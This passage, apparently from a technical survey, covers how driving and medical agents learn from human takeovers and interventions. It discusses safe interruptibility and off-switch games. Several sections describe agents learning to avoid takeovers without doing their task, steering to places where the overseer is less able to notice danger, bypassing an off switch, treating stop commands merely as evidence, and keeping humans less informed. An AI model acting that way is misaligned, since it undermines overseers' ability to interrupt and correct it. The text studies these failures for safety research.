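| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.52 | 0.95 |

In this example the true ratio is 9.9, because the driver let the car drive on in 99% of the approaches without a siren and 10% of those with one. Since braking is worth 0.81, Γ must be below about 2.7 for us to conclude from the log that driving on is better.

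Γ cannot be calculated from the log, because the log doesn't contain the cue. One way to choose a plausible value is to hide a variable that the log does contain and calculate its ratio. In the intensive care records that Pace and colleagues used, the ratio was 48.2 for a patient's age and 3.4 for an orthopedic diagnosis. Setting Γ to 2 would have been far too optimistic for those records.

A cautious agent picks the action with the highest lower bound on its value. With Γ at 10, it brakes at every junction with cars at the kerb, which is correct on the training streets. In the district where half the junctions have such cars, only 1% of those junctions have a siren. Driving on is worth 0.99 there and braking 0.90. Out of 1,000 approaches, the agent would brake at 500, and 495 of those stops would be needless.

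Caution is a bigger drawback when decisions come in sequence. If the car met ten such junctions in a row and the takeovers were independent, it would drive through all ten without a takeover on only about 0.4% of drives. Anything those drives didn't reveal about that plan would have to rest on worst-case assumptions. Pace and colleagues note that guarantees from this kind of analysis remain wide and are often poorly suited to long tasks.

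### Penalizing disagreement between models

Pace and colleagues' own method compares several models that all fit the data, instead of computing strict bounds. In the junction example, one model might have no hidden cue, so that driving on is safe 92% of the time whoever is in control. Another might include a siren, so that driving on is safe only 53% of the time but the driver prevents most of the danger. Both reproduce the log exactly. Pace and colleagues call the difference between their estimates for driving on delphic uncertainty, and it persists even with unlimited data.

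The method trains a set of models with different designs and different starting assumptions about a hidden variable. Each model infers that variable from a whole recorded episode, then predicts the recorded actions and their values. For any new policy, the models produce separate value estimates. During training, the method lowers the target value of an action in proportion to the variance between these estimates:

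new target = old target − λ · variance across models

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pace and colleagues added this penalty to conservative Q-learning, a standard method that learns from a fixed log and already assigns low values to actions that rarely appear in it.

They tested this on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays by deleting up to 14 variables that influenced both treatment and outcome. They then used the deleted variables to estimate how well each learned policy would do. With nothing deleted, the penalized version scored 67.6 and the ordinary version 68.2. With all 14 deleted (a Γ of about 200), they scored 62.2 and 59.3, so the penalty recovered about a third of the 8.9 points that the ordinary version lost. When they deleted one variable at a time, the penalty raised the score by 2.1 to 6.1 points for variables with a ratio above 10. For variables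 with a ratio below 5, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.4.

These results favor the method when hidden influences are strong, but the penalty does not guarantee correct values. The method samples only some of the models that fit the data. If every sampled model leaves out something like the siren, they will all give the same wrong value and the penalty will be small. The evaluation also could not account for influences that the hospital never recorded.

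### Practice and transfer

If the agent can practice, it can use a confounded log as a rough guide and correct the errors through its own experience. Bareinboim and colleagues treat combining recorded data with later practice as a separate learning problem. The method of Juliani and colleagues starts with an upper bound on the value of each state. For a single step, it bounds an action's value in the same way that Ruan and colleagues do for imitation. The bound for driving on is 0.95, which is the upper bound found above with no limit on Γ. For longer tasks, the method also assumes that the agent would have reached the best possible state wherever the logged action differs from the one being evaluated.

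During practice, the agent gets a bonus for moving to states with higher bounds and a matching deduction for leaving them. This arrangement, called potential-based reward shaping, changes how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best, even if errors in the bounds slow learning.

Juliani and colleagues compared agents on 18 versions of simulated robot tasks, each with some of the robot's readings hidden. The agent with shaped rewards earned on average 1.29 times the return of the same agent without them, with a median of 1.09. Leaving out one version lowers the average to 1.14. An agent with memory had a higher average (1.93) but a lower median (0.89), because it did very well in some tasks and failed in others. Shaping did not help when all the joint angles of the one-legged robot were missing.

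The shaped agent is optimistic and explores wherever the log is consistent with high rewards. This is useful in a simulator, but on a road the agent would tend to explore junctions where the driver often took over. Those junctions would get high upper bounds because so little is known about what the car would have done there.

Liao and colleagues combine logs from several places to calculate the effects of actions in a new one, using instruments and variables that indirectly reflect the hidden cue. They then choose the policy whose worst case, across all the estimates that fit the data, is best. For single decisions and simple linear models, they prove that the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data, whereas the bounds based on Γ never close, however much data is added. Four times as much data therefore halves the gap. Numerical experiments supported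 the method, but a test fleet could use it only if its logs contained suitable variables. A randomized proposal might serve as the instrument, and cars at the kerb might reflect the siren.

### Takeovers as a reward signal

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues that penalizes the step before a takeover, needs only the takeovers, whereas the methods so far need a score for what happened. In their analysis, an overseer steps in with a high probability β if their own action looks better than the agent's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The overseer may judge actions by a higher standard than they can meet themselves. Luo and colleagues prove that the agent can approach that standard, while an agent that copies the corrections is limited by the overseer's skill. The guarantee weakens as δ grows, because the overseer then tolerates worse actions.

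They compared these takeovers with takeovers at random moments, using simulated overseers of varying skill. Scores are scaled so that a strong reference policy scores 100.

| Task | Takeovers when the agent's action looks worse | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Two-legged walking | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| One-legged hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 |

After six rounds of practice with a human overseer, which took 20 minutes, a real robot arm inserted a peg successfully in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

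If overseers respond to a cue unrelated to anything the agent observes, their takeovers look random in the log, so the random condition suggests what results to expect in that case. Results were worse on every task with random takeovers. The hopping robot still did well, so part of its performance came from something other than the timing of the takeovers.

Even with perfectly informative sensors, an agent can learn to avoid takeovers without learning to do its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose overseer takes over when the lander descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid takeovers by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away.

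Their analysis describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

takeover rate = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the frequency of action a in state s, and φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer steps in. If the overseer stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy minimizes the sum. But when the overseer stops only a single dangerous action, almost any policy that avoids it does equally well, including useless ones. RLIF favors the most random of these policies, whether or not they complete the task.

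Pronovost and colleagues' alternative, RIFT, starts from an existing policy, such as one trained by behavior cloning, and penalizes departures from it, so the agent changes its behavior mainly where doing so reduces takeovers. In simulations of the lander, a running robot and a two-legged walker, RIFT consistently outperformed RLIF, most clearly when takeovers were uninformative and the starting policy was good. The starting policy must contain knowledge of the task beyond how to avoid takeovers. RIFT barely improved a starting policy that was trained only to avoid takeovers and succeeded nearly half the time. All the overseers were simulated.

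A hidden cue makes φ depend on something the agent cannot observe, so the agent can learn only an average of φ over the cue. There may also be no policy that avoids takeovers altogether, although Pronovost and colleagues' main theorem assumes that one exists. RIFT still worked when they added random false alarms and missed takeovers, but a siren is not random in this sense, because it tends to coincide with cars at the kerb.

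The agent could also reduce takeovers by making the cue harder for the overseer to notice. Suppose sirens sound at 10% of junctions on each of two streets, but roadworks on one street drown out most sirens. The driver hears 90% of sirens on the quiet street and 30% on the noisy one, so sirens prompt takeovers at 9% and 3% of junctions, respectively. The reward is therefore higher on the noisy street, even though the car drives on toward an ambulance at 7% of junctions there, compared with 1% on the quiet street.

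RIFT's penalty for changing the starting policy would discourage this detour if that policy rarely used the noisy street. But if the developers cloned the policy from confounded takeovers, the penalty would also preserve its tendency to brake for cars at the kerb.

### Safe interruptibility

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) calls the pull toward the noisy street an adversarial state incentive. The agent seeks out states where overrides constrain it less, for example by hiding from oversight. Some learning algorithms were meant to avoid this incentive.

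In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong set out to design agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. In their example, a robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors because of these interruptions, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

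In their solution, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy and leaves the task unchanged:

executed policy = θ · I(h) · π_INT + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted, and I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the agent's history h of actions and observations. The factor θ starts below 1 and rises toward it, so the agent keeps trying every action.

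Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. After each step, it moves its estimate for state s and action a toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all next actions a′. The update uses the best next action even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action that actually occurs, so it learns to take interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by drawing the next action from the agent's own policy.

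The interruption rule I in this proof depends only on what the agent observes. It is a function of the agent's history, and in the Q-learning theorem it is a function of the current state alone. Orseau and Armstrong also state that I describes how the agent responds once the button has been pressed, not the person's decision to press it, so the press itself must be part of what the agent observes. Langlois and Everitt allow a wider range of overrides, which can depend on the agent's policy as well as the state, but on nothing else.

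The Q-learning proof requires that the same action in the same state have the same distribution of results, whoever chose it. A driver who brakes for a siren that the car cannot detect breaks this requirement. In the one-step example, the results depend on who chose the action, and the estimates settle at the averages in the log, 0.92 for driving on and 0.70 for braking. The agent therefore learns to drive on, although braking would be better without a driver.

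The agent may even learn to seek interruptions. Suppose the car could take a detour that always scores 0.85. Without a driver, the junction is worth at most 0.81, but Q-learning values it at 0.92 because the driver has been preventing accidents there. The car therefore chooses the junction over the detour.

The guarantee still holds if the hidden cue influences the takeover but not its results. The dispatcher's call is one example, if the reward covers only safety. The off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also meets this condition. Its agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted whenever it enters a marked square, and no hidden information affects that chance.

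Developers could also restore the guarantee by including the button press in the agent's state before it acts, as long as the past adds no further information about what will happen next. When the driver had pressed the button, the agent would then obey at random with a known probability, θ, so the siren could no longer bias the comparison among those moments. But θ has to stay below 1 while the agent learns, so the car would sometimes ignore the button and drive on toward an ambulance, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

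## When the overseer's decision should remain an input

Safe interruptibility aims to stop interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. Another approach keeps the overseer involved after training and gives the agent the overseer's decision as an input. A safety driver who reaches for the brake has probably noticed something, and the car can use that fact even if it never detects what the driver noticed.

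### A wrong decision that reveals the right one

*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) simulates a physician who treats a patient over many visits. At each visit, the physician measures the patient's corticosteroid level, gives or withholds a drug, and then records whether the patient is healthy. The physician's choice also depends on the patient's mood and wealth, which affect how well each treatment works. For privacy reasons, the agent that the hospital wants to install receives only the corticosteroid level.

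The table shows the chance that the patient is healthy after a visit with a low corticosteroid level. The four rows are equally common.

| Mood | Wealth | Physician intends | Healthy if the agent agrees | Healthy if it does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Wealthy | No drug | 20% | 90% |
| Positive | Poor | Drug | 20% | 90% |
| Negative | Wealthy | Drug | 30% | 80% |
| Negative | Poor | No drug | 30% | 80% |

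Always giving the drug leads to health in 55% of these visits, and so does never giving it. The physician achieves only 25%, because they pick the worse treatment in every row. An agent that receives the physician's intended treatment and does the opposite reaches 85%. The agent can infer from the intention which treatment suits the patient's combination of mood and wealth, which is all it needs, even though it can't infer the mood or wealth themselves. When the corticosteroid level is high, the figures are 45% for either fixed treatment, 15% for the physician and 75% for the agent.

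The physician earned a total reward of 4,649 over the simulation, and random treatment earned 12,147. An agent with a complete model of the environment, but no access to the physician's intended treatment, earned 12,162. Remembering earlier visits barely changed this (12,164), because mood and wealth varied independently from visit to visit. The agent that also received the intended treatment earned 19,650.

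The idea dates from a 2015 example in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl. A casino's slot machines detect whether a player is drunk and whether their own lights are blinking. Both factors influence which machine the player picks, and the casino sets the payouts to exploit this. Players win 15% of the time on the machine they prefer. Inspectors who send players to machines at random measure a 30% win rate, the legal minimum. Players who always switched to the other machine would win 45% of the time.

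### What the intended action can add

Zhang and Bareinboim call an agent that receives the human's intended action a counterfactual agent. They compare it with an agent that receives the same observations without the intention, and prove two results:

- The best policy that uses the intention is never worse than the best policy without it.
- The two are equally good if the human acts only on what the agent observes.

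The first result holds because the agent can always ignore the intention. The second holds because the agent could work out the human's decision, using its own random numbers if the human's choice is partly random. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives further conditions, read from the causal diagram, under which knowing the intention does not help the agent.

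Both results compare the best possible policies. The second result does not justify removing the overseer of an agent that is still learning, because an agent with an inaccurate model could still benefit from a person who observes exactly the same things as the agent. The second result also differs from imitability, which concerns how well the agent can do after the human leaves.

The quantity the agent needs is

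E[Y_x | s, x′]

This is the reward Y that would follow if the agent took action x, averaged over the situations where the agent observes s and the human is about to do x′. It is counterfactual because x and x′ can differ. The average reward under do(x) instead covers all situations with observation s, whatever the human intended.

For the 170 junctions with cars at the kerb, the scores from the previous section give these values:

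| Driver is about to | Approaches | With a siren | Score if the car drives on | Score if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 73 | 72 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Let the car drive on | 97 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Here the driver's decision is better in both rows, so following it beats always braking. Across all 1,000 junctions, the best policy without the driver's decision would brake wherever there are cars at the kerb, making 90 needless stops and driving on toward 20 ambulances. With the driver's decision as an input, the car would make 10 needless stops and drive on toward 10 ambulances.

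### Estimating it by randomizing after the intention

Ordinary logs contain only half of such a table, because they show what happened when people did what they intended. To fill in the rest, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a randomized trial with an extra step:

1. Record what the human is about to do, and stop them before they do it.
2. Choose the executed action at random.
3. Record the reward.
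4. Average the rewards separately for each pair of intended and executed actions.

Because chance picks the executed action, differences in average reward among moments with the same intention reflect that action's effect.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when there are only two actions, a separate ordinary randomized trial can supply the missing information about how an action turns out for people who would have chosen the other one. In the casino, one machine pays out 30% of the time to players assigned at random. Half of those players would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. The other half must therefore win 45% of the time, since 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% = 30%. With more than two actions, this equation has too many unknowns to solve.

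Zhang and Bareinboim also tested agents that had to learn how treatment affects health. They discounted later visits, so a patient who was always healthy would score 100. The agent that used intentions averaged 79.3, compared with 50.2 for the agent that didn't use them. Adding 5,000 records of the physician's usual practice cut the learning time from 25 episodes to two.

The main practical difficulty with such a trial is that it has to override people. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the necessary data may not exist. In the siren example, developers could safely randomize the car's action only when the driver would have let the car drive on. Data from those cases is enough if the car is allowed to add braking but never to cancel the driver's braking.

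When the agent makes a sequence of decisions and the hidden influences are new at each step, as mood and wealth were, it can treat the current observation and intention together as its state and use standard reinforcement learning. But a siren lasts for many steps, so the driver's earlier decisions also carry information about it. The agent has to keep an estimate of the hidden cue and update it after each decision.

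### A budget for human advice

Keeping a person available is expensive, so Zhang and Bareinboim also study an agent that may use the human's decision for at most a fraction δ of its running time. At each step, the agent first decides from its current observation whether to consult the human. If it does not, it must act without knowing the human's intended action. Finding the best policy is a harder optimization problem than standard planning, but approximate methods exist.

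| Limit on using the physician's decision (δ) | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never | 12,162 |
| 10% | 13,023 |
| 50% | 15,580 |
| 90% | 18,736 |
| Always | 19,650 |

The reward rises almost in proportion to the budget because advice helps about equally at every visit, raising the chance of health by 30 percentage points at either corticosteroid level.

The driver's advice is most useful when there is a siren, which a car without a microphone can't detect. The car could ask for advice at junctions with cars at the kerb, but it would then miss the driver's warnings at other junctions. The budget also counts only the time when the agent uses the advice, but a driver whom the car consults at one junction in ten still has to listen for sirens on the way there.

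### Timing, stability and adaptation

The method requires the agent to receive the person's intention before anyone acts on it. A physician can enter a proposed treatment and wait, but a driver usually reveals the intention by starting to brake or steer. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, this typically left almost no time before the assistance switched off. Bareinboim and colleagues add that people may change their minds several times, and that only their final intention counts. If the person has already seen the agent's proposal, the intention may partly reflect it.

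The human's way of deciding and the hidden influences on it must also stay the same. Suppose the physician takes a course and starts to choose the better treatment every time. An agent that still does the opposite when the corticosteroid level is low would reduce the share of healthy visits in those cases from 85% to 25%. If the physician's errors are spread evenly, doing the opposite becomes the wrong policy once the physician is right more than half the time.

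A change of place can have a similar effect. On the training streets, there was a siren in 90% of the cases where the driver decided to brake. In the district with fewer sirens, there is one in only 45%. When the driver decides to brake there, following that decision is still better, but by a smaller margin: braking scores 0.81 and driving on scores 0.55.

People may also adapt to the agent. A physician who notices that it always does the opposite could start entering the opposite of what they want, which would again bring the share down to 25%. A physician who gave up and entered treatments at random would bring it to 55%, because the intention would no longer contain any information. The humans in these experiments were simulated and followed fixed rules, so the results don't show how real overseers would react. Developers could watch for such changes by continuing to randomize where safe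 and giving recent decisions more weight.

### Evidence is not obedience

An obedient agent carries out the human's decision, x = x′. A counterfactual agent carries out whichever x has the highest estimated E[Y_x | s, x′]. In the siren example, both rules lead to the same behavior, so a log of good driving would not show which one the car follows. In the medical example, the two rules always select different treatments. Under the counterfactual rule, the physician supplies useful information but has no control over the treatment.

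*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for an agent that people can shut down. The agent must switch off safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, it must neither block nor force that activation, and it must otherwise pursue its goals effectively. An agent that treats a stop command only as evidence fails the first requirement whenever its estimates favor continuing.

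Designers can combine the two rules. The car could always let the driver take over, and use the driver's decisions as evidence only when choosing its own actions, such as how fast to drive after the driver returns control. This loses some performance if the driver is often wrong, but it protects against errors in the car's estimates, which are least reliable where nobody could safely experiment.

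### When both sides have private information

Related research examines when an agent would choose to leave the decision to a human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

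The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it pays 0:

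| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best joint strategy therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

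Always waiting is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human's reveal about the situation. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, never waiting is optimal. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that plausible ways to encourage waiting can backfire:

- **A better-informed human.** In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.
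- **A less-informed assistant.** A bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits in the first two cases. If it can't distinguish some from many, it waits only when there are few, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.
- **More messages from the assistant.** In one game the assistant always waits if it can't send messages. With two possible messages, it waits only after observations that can be arbitrarily rare. With three, it can report everything it observes, and always waiting is optimal again.
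- **Fewer messages from the human.** This can also make the assistant wait less.

More information or communication never lowers the best joint payoff, but it can make better strategies possible that involve less waiting. This guarantee assumes that the person considers what the assistant's waiting implies. If they don't, giving them more information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep them less informed.

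*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on what the human takes a request for oversight to mean. A warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf that its operator cannot see. Its planned grasp is worth −840 if the shelf is damaged and +430 if not. The operator believes there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she would respond to a request by stopping the grasp.

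### For and against deference

Always deferring can make the human worse off. In the file example, an assistant that always waits gives up 3/4 of a point on average. In the siren example, a car that obeys every decision to drive on will sometimes ignore a danger that only its radar has detected.

The first reason to defer to the overseer is that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximize such payoffs may be cause for concern. They also derive their best strategies by assuming that both sides know the rules of the game and coordinate perfectly, and that asking has no downside. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

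The file example can show what happens if the assistant has the payoffs wrong. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 may have a payoff of −10 instead of −1, and only the person knows when it does. When the payoff is −10, an assistant that runs legacy code without asking averages (3 − 10 + 5)/4 = −0.5, while one that always waits gets 0 because the person never allows the code. Acting without asking is still the better policy unless the chance of the worse payoff exceeds 60%. If the worse payoff is −100, always waiting is better once that chance exceeds about 3%.
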